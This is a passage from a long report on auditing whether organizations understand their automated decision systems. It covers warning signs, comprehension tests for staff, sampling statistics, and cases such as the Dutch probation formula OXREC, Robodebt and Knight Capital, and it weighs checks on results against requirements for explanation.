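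These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. If a fifth of the systems were lost, the same sign would flag 1,600 lost systems and 1,600 sound ones, so half the alarms would be correct. An auditor can therefore look first where a loss is more likely, such as in systems that have changed owners several times.

A warning sign can be useful even if five out of six systems it flags are not lost. In the original example, a flagged system is more than three times as likely to be lost as an average one, while only 100 of the 7,700 unflagged systems, or 1.3 percent, are lost. The sign is good enough for deciding which systems to examine first, provided the examination is cheap and does no damage, but it is far too unreliable to justify a fine or a public accusation.

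### When combining signs helps

An auditor can reduce false alarms by examining only systems that show two warning signs. This works well if the signs are independent, meaning that having one does not make the other more likely, either among systems the organization can no longer explain or among those it still can. If each sign appears in 80 percent of the systems it can't explain and 20 percent of those it can, both appear in 64 percent of the first group and only 4 percent of the second.

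| Signs required | Lost systems flagged | Sound systems flagged | Share of flagged systems that are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Two independent signs | 320 | 380 | 46% |
| Three independent signs | 256 | 76 | 77% |
| Two strongly correlated signs | 360 | 1,520 | 19% |

However, the auditor misses 244 of the 500 lost systems when she requires three independent signs, compared with 100 when she requires only one. If she instead examined every system with at least one of two independent signs, she would find 480 of the lost systems but would also have to examine 3,420 sound ones.

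The last row of the table is probably more realistic for many pairs of indicators. It assumes that the second sign appears in 90 percent of the lost systems that have the first, and in 80 percent of the sound systems that have it. Each sign alone is as accurate as before, but requiring both raises the share of correct alarms only from 17 to 19 percent. A system's age could easily cause this overlap. Old systems tend to contain dead code, and their original programmers have often left, so a low truck factor may add little information once dead code has been found.

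An organization can check for such overlap without knowing which of its systems are lost. In the correlated example, the second sign appears in about 82 percent of systems with the first sign and 5 percent of those without it. If the signs were independent, the figures would be about 30 and 21 percent. A gap as wide as 82 versus 5 percent means the organization is largely counting the same thing twice.

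Signs from different sources are more likely to be independent. For example, dead code and lost appeals have less in common than dead code and a low truck factor. But a large system may have more dead code and more lost appeals simply because it has more code and affects more people, so comparing shares is usually safer than comparing totals. It also helps to compare old systems with other old systems.

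To replace the invented percentages with real ones, someone would have to record the signs for many systems, then check whether staff can explain the decisions made by a random sample of them, including systems with no signs. If staff cannot explain the decisions of 5 percent of systems, a sample of 100 would contain only about five such systems, too few to show whether a sign appears in 80 percent of them or 40 percent. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 50. Few organizations have 1,000 systems, so a regulator or industry body would probably have to pool results from many organizations.

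## Tests an auditor can run

An auditor can use warning signs to choose which systems to examine first. To find out whether an organization still understands a system, she has to ask its staff about real decisions and grade their answers. The table lists four such tests. The time limits and scoring rules below are illustrations, not accepted standards.

| Test | What staff do | Established practice | Proposed addition |
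|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Rebuild past decisions from records | An independent person re-performs the decision | Timing the organization's own staff on the same cases |
| Justify | Name the authority for each step | Auditors trace requirements to code and back | Scoring a decision by its weakest step |
| Predict | Say what altered cases would yield | Testers run software on cases with known results | Marking the staff's predictions, not the software |
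| Consistency | Explain the same decisions in two separate teams | Researchers compare independent raters | Applying this to an organization's explanations |

### Rebuilding past decisions

The auditor first compares the total on the organization's list of the past year's decisions with another record, such as payments from its bank account, because the list may leave some out. She then draws about 60 decisions at random and gives each to an employee who neither built the system nor handled that case. The employee has half a day to show which inputs, rules and software version produced the result, and may use any record or ask any colleague.

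Meanwhile, an independent person who has the inputs and the written rules, but not the result, works out what the decision should have been. The auditor then compares that answer with the recorded result and the employee's account.

| Independent result | Employee's account | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the record | Leads step by step to the recorded result | Pass |
| Matches the record | Omits a step or gets one wrong | Fail |
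| Differs from the record | Leads to the recorded result and explains the difference | Pass, but the decision or the written rules need correcting |
| Differs from the record | Cannot explain the difference | Fail |
| Either | Unfinished after half a day | Fail, then continue without a limit |

The extra time helps show what kind of failure it is. If three teams find the answer together the next morning, the knowledge was scattered. If nobody has found it after a month, the organization has probably lost it or never had it.

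Comparing only the final results would overstate how well people understand the decisions. If a lender approves 90 percent of applications, someone who writes "approved" on every file will match 90 percent of the records without understanding any of them.

An independent person who re-performs a decision can repeat the organization's mistake. Anyone who averaged incomes as Robodebt's designers intended would have calculated the same false debts, and anyone who used the attributes Equifax supplied would have found nothing wrong with its scores. The re-performance should therefore start from the earliest available records, such as payslips or the credit report.

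Managers who know about the test in advance can prepare their best employees for it. The auditor can prevent this by choosing employees at random and revealing the cases on the morning of the test. This takes people away from their work without notice, and some will do badly because they are nervous, which is one reason to let them ask colleagues. The test also takes a lot of time. If each case takes the employee four hours and the independent person three, 60 cases take 420 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work for one person. The independent person will also make mistakes. An error rate of 5 percent would produce about three false alarms in 60 cases, so a third person should settle disagreements.

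### A faulty risk score in the Dutch probation service

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security carried out a very large re-performance, described in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). It examined OXREC, a formula that the probation service began using in 2018 to estimate the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. The service includes the result in its reports to prosecutors and judges. OXREC is public and fairly simple. It adds up weights for thirteen facts about a person, such as age and drug misuse, and converts the total into a percentage.

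The inspectors compared the service's program code with the published research and found that the software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everybody else. It also treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there, and it used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse instead of 0.571. In this type of model, a weight w multiplies the underlying rate of reoffending by e^w, so the software multiplied the rate by 1.67 for drug misuse instead of 1.77. That difference is too small to notice by looking at the results. The version history and design documents showed that all three faults dated from the launch.

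The service had also dropped two of the original inputs. It gave everyone the same average value for migration background, to avoid discrimination, and it calculated every score as if nobody had a severe mental illness.

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated all of the roughly 2.9 million possible input combinations. They calculated the result for each one twice, first as the developers intended and then as the service's software did it.

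| Risk category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are shares of possible combinations, not of people. The inspectors did not measure how often the system is wrong in practice, although DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that it "gets it wrong 20% of the time". The simulation counts a combination that the service sees every week the same as one that no real suspect has ever had, so the true share could be higher or lower. The service could find the true share by recalculating its real assessments, of which it makes more than 43,500 a year, although it would lack the data on severe mental illness.

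The software's percentages never exactly matched what the developers intended. The formula was published, so anyone who had worked out a handful of cases by hand would almost certainly have noticed in 2018, but the faults lasted about seven years. The inspectors found too few software tests, no single person or committee in charge of the algorithms, and knowledge scattered across the three organizations that make up the service.

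The inspectors warned the service in July 2025, and it had stopped using the formula by February 2026, according to DutchNews.nl. The inspectors did not investigate how the wrong scores affected advice or sentences. Probation officers' own conclusions matched the score in 78 percent of cases, but they might have reached many of those conclusions without it.

### Tracing each step to its authority

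For the second test, the auditor takes decisions that staff have been able to reconstruct and lists every step that could have changed the outcome. Staff name the rule behind each step and the law or policy that authorized it on the date of the decision. A lawyer who has not seen their answers then judges whether each source supports the step. A step gets two points if the source supports it, one if the source is out of date or open to argument, and none if there is no source.

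A decision should get the score of its weakest step, because an average can hide a step taken without authority. In the stopped payment described at the start, staff could probably have found authority for recording the missed appointment, judging the excuse and counting the failures. After April 2022 they could not have found any for cancelling the payment without a further decision. With three of the four steps passing, the average would have been 75 percent, even though the cancellation was unlawful.

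The auditor should also work in the other direction, from recent changes in the law to the code, as Deloitte's reviewers did for part of the job-seeker system. This reveals duties that nobody has built into the software, in addition to the rules without authority that the auditor finds by starting from the code.

A statistical model needs a different kind of authority, because no law sets its weights. Staff should be able to show who approved each input and what evidence supported it. OXREC would have failed this test too. The probation service defined eleven of its thirteen inputs differently from the developers. For example, the developers counted only paid work as employment, while the service also counted volunteering and looking after children. The developers' research therefore did not justify using the same weights.

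Two other inputs, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, raised a legal problem. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats both as likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and accepts them only under strict conditions, such as proof that they substantially improve the predictions. The Inspectorate found that the service had never compared OXREC's performance with and without them. The service had argued in 2020 that the neighbourhood score had very little effect on the result, which suggests that the score was not needed.

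Lawyers can disagree, as those advising on Robodebt did in 2014 and 2017. The auditor can have two lawyers work separately and report where they differ, which doubles the cost. Neither lawyer should depend on the organization for work. This test, if done by outside lawyers, is the one most likely to have exposed Robodebt, because its staff could easily have passed the reconstruction and prediction tests.

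This test is also the easiest to cheat on, because a team with a month's notice can write the missing citations. To protect against this, the auditor can count only documents that existed before she announced the audit, checking their dates against backups or the version history. She may need a specialist for this, and some old systems have no usable history. The rule is also harsh on staff who honestly repaired their records. She can score new documents separately, since they may help the organization explain its decisions from now on but are no evidence that it could before.

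### Predicting altered cases

An auditor can use the software to test how well staff understand it. She changes one or two facts in a real case and has staff write down the result they expect, and why, before she runs the case on a copy of the system. In ordinary known-outcome testing, by contrast, staff use cases they understand to check the software.

The simple lender from the first section, with its cut-off of 0.25, refused an applicant whose debts were half her income. Staff who understand the model should say that she would still be refused if her debts were 0.48 of her income, where the estimate is 0.253, but accepted if they were 0.45, where it is 0.232. Knowing only that less debt is better would not be enough to predict both decisions.

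The choice of cases affects how much a good score means. If the change makes no difference in 16 of 20 cases, someone who always writes "same result" scores 80 percent. A better test uses ten cases in which the result changes and ten in which it does not. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin has only about a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more right.

Nobody can work out the exact output of a model with millions of parameters in their head. For such a model, the auditor can let staff use any tool except the model itself, and accept predictions that get the direction and rough size of a change in output right. She should still report how far off the predictions were, because an applicant who asks what would have changed a refusal needs more than a direction.

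This test also catches explanations that staff invent afterwards. People who do not know why a case came out as it did can usually think of a reason that fits, but the auditor can test what that reason implies. If staff say a lender refused an applicant because of her high card balance, the auditor can ask them how much her score would rise if the balance were halved, and then run that case. An invented reason will sometimes pass one check by luck, but it is unlikely to pass ten.

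The main cost is the test copy, which has to match the live system exactly. A test on any of Knight Capital's seven updated servers would have missed the problem on the eighth, which had not been updated. Some old systems have no test copy, and building one could easily cost more than the rest of the audit.

Prediction is also the only one of these tests that can cover code nobody has used recently. Knight's Power Peg code had handled no orders since 2003, so even a huge sample of the firm's orders from early 2012 would have missed it. An auditor would have had to make up an order with the old flag set and ask staff what each server would do with it.

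Staff can take the same test before they install a repair. They predict how many of, say, 1,000 old cases will come out differently, then run them through the repaired software. If they expect 12 changes and get 400, they do not understand the repair well enough to install it. In 2023 this test might have caught the faulty repair to the job-seeker system that led to 99 wrongful penalties, but only if the old cases had included people whose demerits an official had later removed.

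### Having two teams explain the same decisions

The auditor can also give the same 20 decisions to two teams, such as the complaints office and the engineers, who work separately. Each team writes down the main reason for every decision, the authority for it, and what would have changed the result.

Some agreement will occur by chance. Suppose a benefits agency stops payments for one of three reasons, which account for 60, 30 and 10 percent of cases. Two teams that guessed the reason in those proportions would agree in 46 percent of cases (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the teams agree on 16 of 20 decisions, or 80 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement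 than expected by chance.

Disagreement between the two teams is more informative than agreement, because teams that have learned the same wrong explanation will agree every time. Managers can arrange this by giving both teams the same script. Both departments behind Robodebt publicly maintained that the scheme was lawful. The auditor should therefore use decisions that she has also had re-performed, which requires no extra re-performance if she takes them from the first test. Using a second team roughly doubles the staff time for those 20 cases.

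Some disagreements are harmless. Teams may give different main reasons for a credit refusal because they used different baselines, so the auditor has to give them all the same baseline first. If they still disagree, she can bring them together to see whether each team simply held part of the explanation.

### How many cases to test

An auditor can use random sampling to put a limit on how often staff fail to explain decisions, though not to prove that they can explain every one. If staff would fail on 5 percent of all decisions, each randomly chosen case has a 0.95 chance of passing, and the chance that 59 cases all pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. So if the auditor tests 59 random cases and finds no failures, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. This means that if the rate were 5 percent or more, the method would wrongly clear the system less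 than 5 percent of the time, not that there is a 95 percent chance that this particular system is below the limit.

| Failure rate to rule out | Random cases needed, all passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A 5 percent limit may not be very reassuring. The Australian job-seeker system made about 9,000 non-compliance decisions a day, and 5 percent of those is 450.

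The auditor has to fix the number of cases in advance. If she finds a failure and keeps drawing cases until she has 59 passes in a row, the calculation no longer holds. To allow for one failure and still rule out a failure rate of 5 percent, she should plan for 93 cases.

If staff cannot explain 6 of 60 randomly chosen decisions, the best estimate of the failure rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.8 to 20.5 percent. For a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year, that means staff might be unable to explain as few as 3,800 or as many as 20,500. The result shows that failures are not just rare accidents, but if the next audit found four, the drop would not be enough to support a claim that the organization had improved.

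### Why rare paths and recent changes need extra cases

A simple random sample consists mostly of ordinary cases, which staff see every day and are most likely to understand. Suppose 500 of those 100,000 decisions go through a special rule that nobody can explain. A random sample of 59 has about a 74 percent chance (0.995⁵⁹) of containing none of them. The auditor would probably report no failures, and her limit of 5 percent would be correct, even though none of the 500 people could get an explanation.

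Auditors should test extra cases on recently changed code because staff have had little time to learn how it behaves and the documents may still describe the old version. Equifax's wrong scores and Knight's trading losses both began with code changes.

The auditor can divide the decisions into groups that do not overlap and draw more cases from the risky ones. In this invented example, she tests 80 cases:

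| Group | Decisions in the year | Cases tested | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94,000 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Code changed in the past six months | 5,000 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Rare path | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Staff failed on 15 of the 80 cases, or 19 percent, but that greatly overstates the overall failure rate because half of the cases came from the two risky groups. To estimate the overall rate, she multiplies each group's failure rate by its number of decisions and adds the results. This gives 2,350 + 1,000 + 500 = 3,850 failures, or about 3.9 percent of all decisions. She should also report each group's rate separately, since the organization most needs to know about the 50 percent failure rate on the rare path, though that rate is very rough because it comes from only 20 cases.

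This makes her findings less precise for ordinary decisions, which affect most people. She also needs to know which path each decision took, and an organization that has lost track of its system may be unable to tell her. In that case, she can look for unusual inputs or results, such as the largest debts or the longest penalties.

### Requests from outside

Customers, researchers and journalists cannot test an organization's staff, but they can ask for an explanation and judge the answer. The case of the Austrian phone customer showed how one credit firm responded. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had real customers send requests to seven insurers that together held 90 to 95 percent of the Swedish home insurance market. The customers asked how the company had set their premium, citing their right under EU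 data law to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions. None of the replies was complete. They took between two hours and two and a half months to arrive and ranged from 50 to 600 words.

The researchers later extended the exercise to 26 insurers in Sweden, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland. Two never answered. Many named factors such as the customer's address or age, but they rarely said how much each counted, and no reply covered everything that must have gone into the price. Several cited business secrecy, though some of those were otherwise quite open. Others denied making automated decisions at all, and one Finnish insurer said a price was an offer, not a decision.

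Each insurer received only one request, because several identical letters within a few weeks could have alerted it to the study. This guarded against specially prepared answers, but the researchers could not check whether a company would give two customers the same explanation. They also could not tell whether an insurer that sent a vague letter did not understand its pricing or did not want to reveal it. An insurer's pricing experts may know the formula well but never see the customer's letter. All the requests predate the EU court's 2025 judgment on the right to an explanation, so a new round could show whether the answers have improved.

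For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 public-records requests in 23 US states about six programs that governments used to make predictions about people or events. They wanted to assess how useful and fair the programs were and learn what policy judgements they contained. In almost every case, the governments did not provide enough information to do so.

Overly broad claims of trade secrecy caused some of the trouble, but agencies also cannot release records that nobody made. *Algorithmic Transparency for Governments*, MIPLC's summary of a talk by Brauneis, reports that his first proposed remedy is for governments to create proper records of what they want an algorithm to achieve and how they introduced and validated it. He also thinks that contractors should have to tell agencies enough about how they developed their algorithms.

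A public-records request tests comprehension better than a customer's letter in one respect, because a reply that no records exist is itself evidence. That evidence isn't conclusive, since officials may know things they never wrote down, or the clerk may have searched in the wrong place. The 42 requests also covered only six programs, which the researchers chose for being widely used and well reviewed, not at random from all government software. Popular programs might be expected to have better records than most, though.

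### Audits of Dutch government algorithms

National auditors can see much more than outsiders. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) examined how the central government used algorithms. According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, one aim was to find out how far government bodies were aware of, and in control of, their algorithms. The auditors concluded that the algorithms they had examined "were not black boxes", because they could be analysed. But users may still not understand an algorithm that experts can analyse, as happened with OXREC.

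*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) describes how the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine algorithms at nine organizations. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors developed one in consultation with government organizations and applied it to each of the nine. The algorithms ranged from simple tools, such as one that helped send traffic fines to the right address, to more complex ones. Some made decisions partly automatically.

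The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against basic requirements, and six failed (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The auditors chose all nine by analysing risks, so the failure rate can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms. Even if the nine had been a random sample, the confidence interval for that rate would run from 30 to 93 percent. The requirements also cover more than whether staff understand an algorithm, so one they understood perfectly could still fail for weak data security.

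Withdrawing an algorithm also has drawbacks. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays Dutch state pensions and other benefits, stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets. The auditors warned that civil servants might then have more manual work and receive fewer alerts about possible misuse. The probation service told the Inspectorate that suspending OXREC would seriously disrupt its work.

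In 2024 the Court of Audit asked more broadly how much AI the government used. The 70 organizations it investigated reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a legal news summary. Because the organizations reported the systems themselves, the count may omit some they had forgotten or did not regard as AI. The probation service, for example, did not consider OXREC to be AI, though the Inspectorate did. When the inspectors examined the service, it had not yet entered OXREC in the government's public register of algorithms, so an auditor sampling from that register could not have selected it.

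### The European Central Bank's review of banks' models

The largest of these audits examined the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019 for the *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). They selected credit models mainly by the amount of lending involved and by signs of poor performance, which is similar to sampling more cases from risky decisions. The credit models they examined covered 66 percent of the relevant lending.

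The investigators recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings, about 29 per investigation, and rated about 30 percent of them serious. The ECB still concluded that banks could generally keep using their models, with restrictions on some. Many of the shortcomings concerned statistical methods, and some arose because national authorities had read the same rules differently, so the total is a poor measure of how well banks understood their models.

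Other findings relate more directly to the three abilities. In about a third of the cases involving loans to households and small businesses, banks could not link a renegotiated loan to the original, so they could not fully reconstruct their losses on the original, although their models rely on such losses. Where the rules let banks design their own approach, the ECB often ordered them to document and justify it better.

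The ECB also reviewed how 55 of the banks managed their models, using questionnaires, documents and short visits. Almost half had missing or incomplete principles for documenting models, and some internal audit departments had too few staff with the necessary knowledge or skills. Banks often had no dedicated process to maintain and improve senior managers' understanding of the systems that rate borrowers. Whether a bank has such a process doesn't prove how well its managers understand the systems. The supervisors could have tested that by giving the managers a few altered loan applications and asking them to predict the ratings.

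The ECB took more care than most auditors to check its own work. The investigators used common methods, and experts from the ECB and from a national authority that had not taken part in the visit then checked each draft report for consistency. This should have made two teams less likely to rate the same weakness differently, as happened with the two sets of ratings in Deloitte's review. The ECB began preparing in early 2016 but did not publish its results until more than five years later, by which time some of the banks had probably changed the models it had examined.

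## Whether checking results can replace understanding

An audit of whether staff can explain 60 decisions may take more than 400 working hours. The organization could spend those hours checking whether its decisions were accurate and fair, which is probably what most applicants and claimants want to know. If they were, it may not matter that nobody can explain how the software made them.

### The case for judging results

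The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that checking results can replace understanding in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors trust such drugs because evidence shows that patients who take them do better. London also warned that a convincing explanation can mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would make the disease less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

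London concluded that hospitals should test diagnostic AI carefully on real cases and put its accuracy ahead of whether anyone can follow its reasoning. A less accurate model misses more disease, so he called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else from them. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but treats London's point as the best objection to that view.

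A lender can test results in the same way. Without looking inside its model, it can compare predicted defaults with actual ones and check how often it refuses men and women with similar finances. Such checks can be more reliable than explanations. For example, counting refusals by gender would have exposed the credit models that Slack and colleagues built to fool explanation programs. People's decisions are also hard to explain. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that intensive care doctors often admit patients partly on intuition, and that critics may hold AI to a higher standard.

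Financial regulators have moved some way towards accepting checks on results in place of understanding. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026, says that for some models, comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. It also describes how banks can compare a model's outputs with what later happened. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, goes further, suggesting that regulators could let firms use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the usual standards of explainability if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones.

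The UK's FCA calls its approach to AI "outcomes-focused", according to *AI regulation in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP. But the FCA does not look only at results, since the guidance it published in October 2026 also covers governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

### Would result checks have worked in these cases?

At Knight Capital, comparing the orders entering and leaving the router would have been enough to limit the losses, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed. If a check had blocked each of the 212 parent orders as soon as the router bought or sold 100 shares too many, Knight would have ended up with about 21,200 unwanted shares, whereas it actually traded 397 million. The engineers would still have had to find the fault before they could safely restart the router, but they could have looked for it without losing about $10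 million a minute.

The same approach would have failed for the Australian job seekers whose payments the system cancelled after the law had changed from "must" to "may". All 964 had a recorded third failure and no accepted excuse, so a checker who compared the results with the business rule would have judged every cancellation correct. The checker would have needed to know the new law to see that they were all unlawful.

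Robodebt is an intermediate case because checking its results required some knowledge of the law. Recalculating a few debts from payslips would have exposed the errors to a checker who knew that the law counts income by the fortnight, but a checker who thought a yearly average was good enough would have approved the debts.

On London's argument, an organization therefore does not need to understand how a system works, but it still needs to understand what a correct result is. This need is easy to overlook in a drug trial, because everybody agrees that it is better for patients to survive. In a benefits system, the correct result depends on the wording of a law, which people can misread.

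His argument also assumes that an organization gives up some accuracy when it insists on understanding. That may be true of a diagnostic model with millions of parameters. But the two Australian systems applied fairly simple rules, and writing down the section of the law behind each rule would not have made any decision less accurate. Even for statistical models, the trade-off needs evidence. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest making developers show how much better a complex model performs than simpler ones in various scenarios.

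### Where checks on results fail

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Houston's school district could not check its teacher ratings against each teacher's true quality because nobody had an independent measure of it. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, banks can also find it hard to get known correct answers for testing some newer uses of generative AI.

In other cases the outcome is known only later, or only for some people. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and refuses 300. Two years later, 35 of the 700 borrowers, or 5 percent, have defaulted. The lender can't tell from this low default rate whether its model separates good borrowers from bad ones, because it doesn't know how many of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. Its records would be the same even if 285 of them would have repaid, in which case their default rate would also have been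 5 percent and the model would have been useless.

The lender could find out by approving 60 of the refused applicants at random. If the model is useless, about three of them will default. If the refused applicants are riskier, with a default rate of 25 percent, about 15 will. This experiment costs the lender money and takes two years, during which the lender may keep refusing people for no good reason.

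Good average results can also hide rare failures, and a random sample of cases can miss them. Past results apply only to similar cases in similar conditions. Knight could have watched its router handle a million ordinary orders correctly without learning what the router would do with an order that activated Power Peg.

London discusses a medical example of the same problem. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the ranking to choose who needed intensive care, it could have denied asthma patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

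London's answer is to use a model only for the specific decisions somebody has tested it on. This is sensible, but it requires some of the understanding that his argument seemed to make unnecessary. Someone has to know enough about the model's data to see that predicting deaths under normal care differs from choosing who gets that care. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* makes a related objection to the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because operators have to know enough about the machines to control the ways they can fail.

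### Do explanations help people find errors?

Requiring explanations has its own problems, because people tend to trust a system more when it comes with one. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust in it. In an experiment for *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased both people's trust in an AI system and their feeling that they understood it. Nearly all of the increase in trust (0.239 of 0.255 points) was statistically linked to the increase in that feeling. The experiment did not measure whether people could tell when the system was wrong.

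*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counted how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's. A useful explanation should persuade people to switch much more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

| Participants and explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
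| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Written explanations persuaded people inexperienced with AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They worked better for experienced people, but bar charts misled that group slightly more often than they helped.

AI predictions can mislead professionals too. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomized experiment in which hospital clinicians diagnosed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from baseline with an ordinary model and its explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

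According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, those explanations showed the model's fault by highlighting its use of irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This is a problem for a common defence of explanations. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that they help experts settle disagreements with an AI system mostly when its errors are systematic, as they were in this experiment.

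Other results are less discouraging. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written and visual explanations made no significant difference to how well people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which explanations of causes helped people notice when an AI was unreliable. The form of the explanation probably matters, as does what people have to do with it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recommends making users look for errors, for example by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong.

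These experiments are weak evidence against testing comprehension, because the participants read explanations that someone else had supplied. An employee who has to predict the outcome of an altered case cannot pass the test by finding an explanation convincing.

The experiments also suggest that an official who approves each automated decision may not catch many errors. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board consider it more important for firms to keep overall accountability than to have a person approve each decision.

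### How much understanding to require

Neither approach works everywhere, so how much understanding an organization needs should depend on the decision. Many writers on medical AI take a similar view. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* concludes that explanations matter more in some clinical uses than in others.

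A reasonable rule is to require more understanding when a wrong decision would do serious harm, when that harm would be irreversible, and when nobody can specify a correct result without knowing how or why the system decides. The number of people affected also matters. Wrongly refusing one person a €10 phone contract does little harm, but a credit firm that makes the same mistake about a million people does a lot.

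The rule's weakness is that an organization that has lost track of a system may misjudge the stakes. Knight's staff would presumably have rated an unused function as harmless. Every organization should therefore know at least what its system can affect, what a correct result looks like, and how to stop it. Even this minimum would have been hard to meet. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting its router, and the Australian system cancelled 45 people's payments after officials had told it to pause.

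| | Trade | Loan refusal | Stopped benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | Up to the firm's survival, within minutes | From a minor inconvenience to a lost home purchase | Missed rent or meals |
| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely in full | Partly, if the lender reconsiders in time | Back pay restores the money, but not a lost home |
| Can someone specify a correct result? | Yes, for the quantity ordered | For the facts used, but only on average for the risk | Yes, if they know the law |
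| Main safeguard | Automatic checks that stop orders | Tests of results, plus staff who can explain a case | Staff who can reconstruct, justify and predict |

In automated trading, fast checks on results should come first, because software can send orders faster than any employee can reason through a fault. Stopping trading is also relatively safe, although it may leave the firm with positions it still has to sell. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the central bank is considering such controls for AI trading. The firm can investigate how the fault happened afterwards, but engineers should be able to predict what a repair will do before they install it. A check on order quantities would not have exposed the altered models at Two Sigma, because the orders presumably matched the models' output.

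A lender has no safe default, since refusing everyone harms applicants and approving everyone could ruin the lender. It can use a complex model if tests show that it is more accurate and treats groups fairly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would attach conditions, including frequent tests of whether results stay stable, monitoring of outputs, and readiness to stop using the model quickly. These checks cover applicants as a group, but a refused applicant whose file contains a mistake also needs someone who can trace the decision to the facts behind it and work out what a correction would change. Staff do not need to follow every parameter in the model to do that.

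Stopping a benefit calls for the most understanding, even if the agency's decisions are nearly always correct. *“Just” accuracy?*, a reply to London, argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. The same reasoning applies to someone who loses the money she lives on, because she needs the reasons to challenge the decision. Staff should be able to reconstruct, justify and predict such decisions before the software makes any, and again each time the law changes. If they cannot, the agency should keep paying until they can. It may overpay some people and have to ask for the money back, but it can calculate those debts properly, while a claimant who has been evicted cannot wait for a correction.

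## What regulators can demand and inspect

Regulators have written their most detailed requirements for understanding automated decisions with banks in mind, even though an agency that stops people's benefits needs to understand its decisions better than most organizations do. The table compares five sets of rules, leaving out duties described earlier, such as complying with the market access rule that Knight Capital broke and lenders' duty to give reasons for refusals.

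| Rules | Systems covered | Evidence of understanding | Who checks before harm occurs | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on banks' models | Complex statistical, economic or financial models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | Documents, a list of models and tests, all recommended and none required | The bank's own reviewers, and examiners if they look | Nothing for ignoring the guidance itself, but action is possible if the bank breaks a law or operates unsafely |
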